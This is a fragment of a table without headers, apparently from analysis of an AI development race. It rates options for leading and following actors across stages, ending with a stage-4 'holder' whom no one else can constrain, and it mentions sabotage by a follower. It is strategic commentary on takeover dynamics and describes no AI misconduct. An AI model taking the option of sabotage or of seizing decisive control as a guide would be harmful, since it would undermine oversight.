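| 2, leader | Can continue for years; doubtful for safety (J) | Open for weeks (E); longer with a law and limits on rivals (J) | Open for days or weeks (E) | Not yet viable; preparation is (J) |
| 2, follower | Likely choice if close behind (M) | Open if the terms do not lock in its position (M) | Only if far behind and trusting (M) | Attractive if it also stops the leader (M) |
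| 3, leader | Very tempting; likely to defeat its purpose (J) | Only with inspectors already in place (J) | Open until the follower catches up; more useful than before (M) | Only if prepared earlier; otherwise a brief shutdown (J) |
| 3, follower | Small chance of success; sabotage may look better (M) | Only under joint rules (J) | Reasonable if it cannot win and trusts the leader (M) | Strong reason to seek it (M) |
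| 4, holder | No longer needed (J) | Its own choice (J) | Its own choice (J) | A promise nobody can enforce (J) |
| 4, everyone else | Closed (J) | Closed (J) | No effect (J) | Closed (J) |
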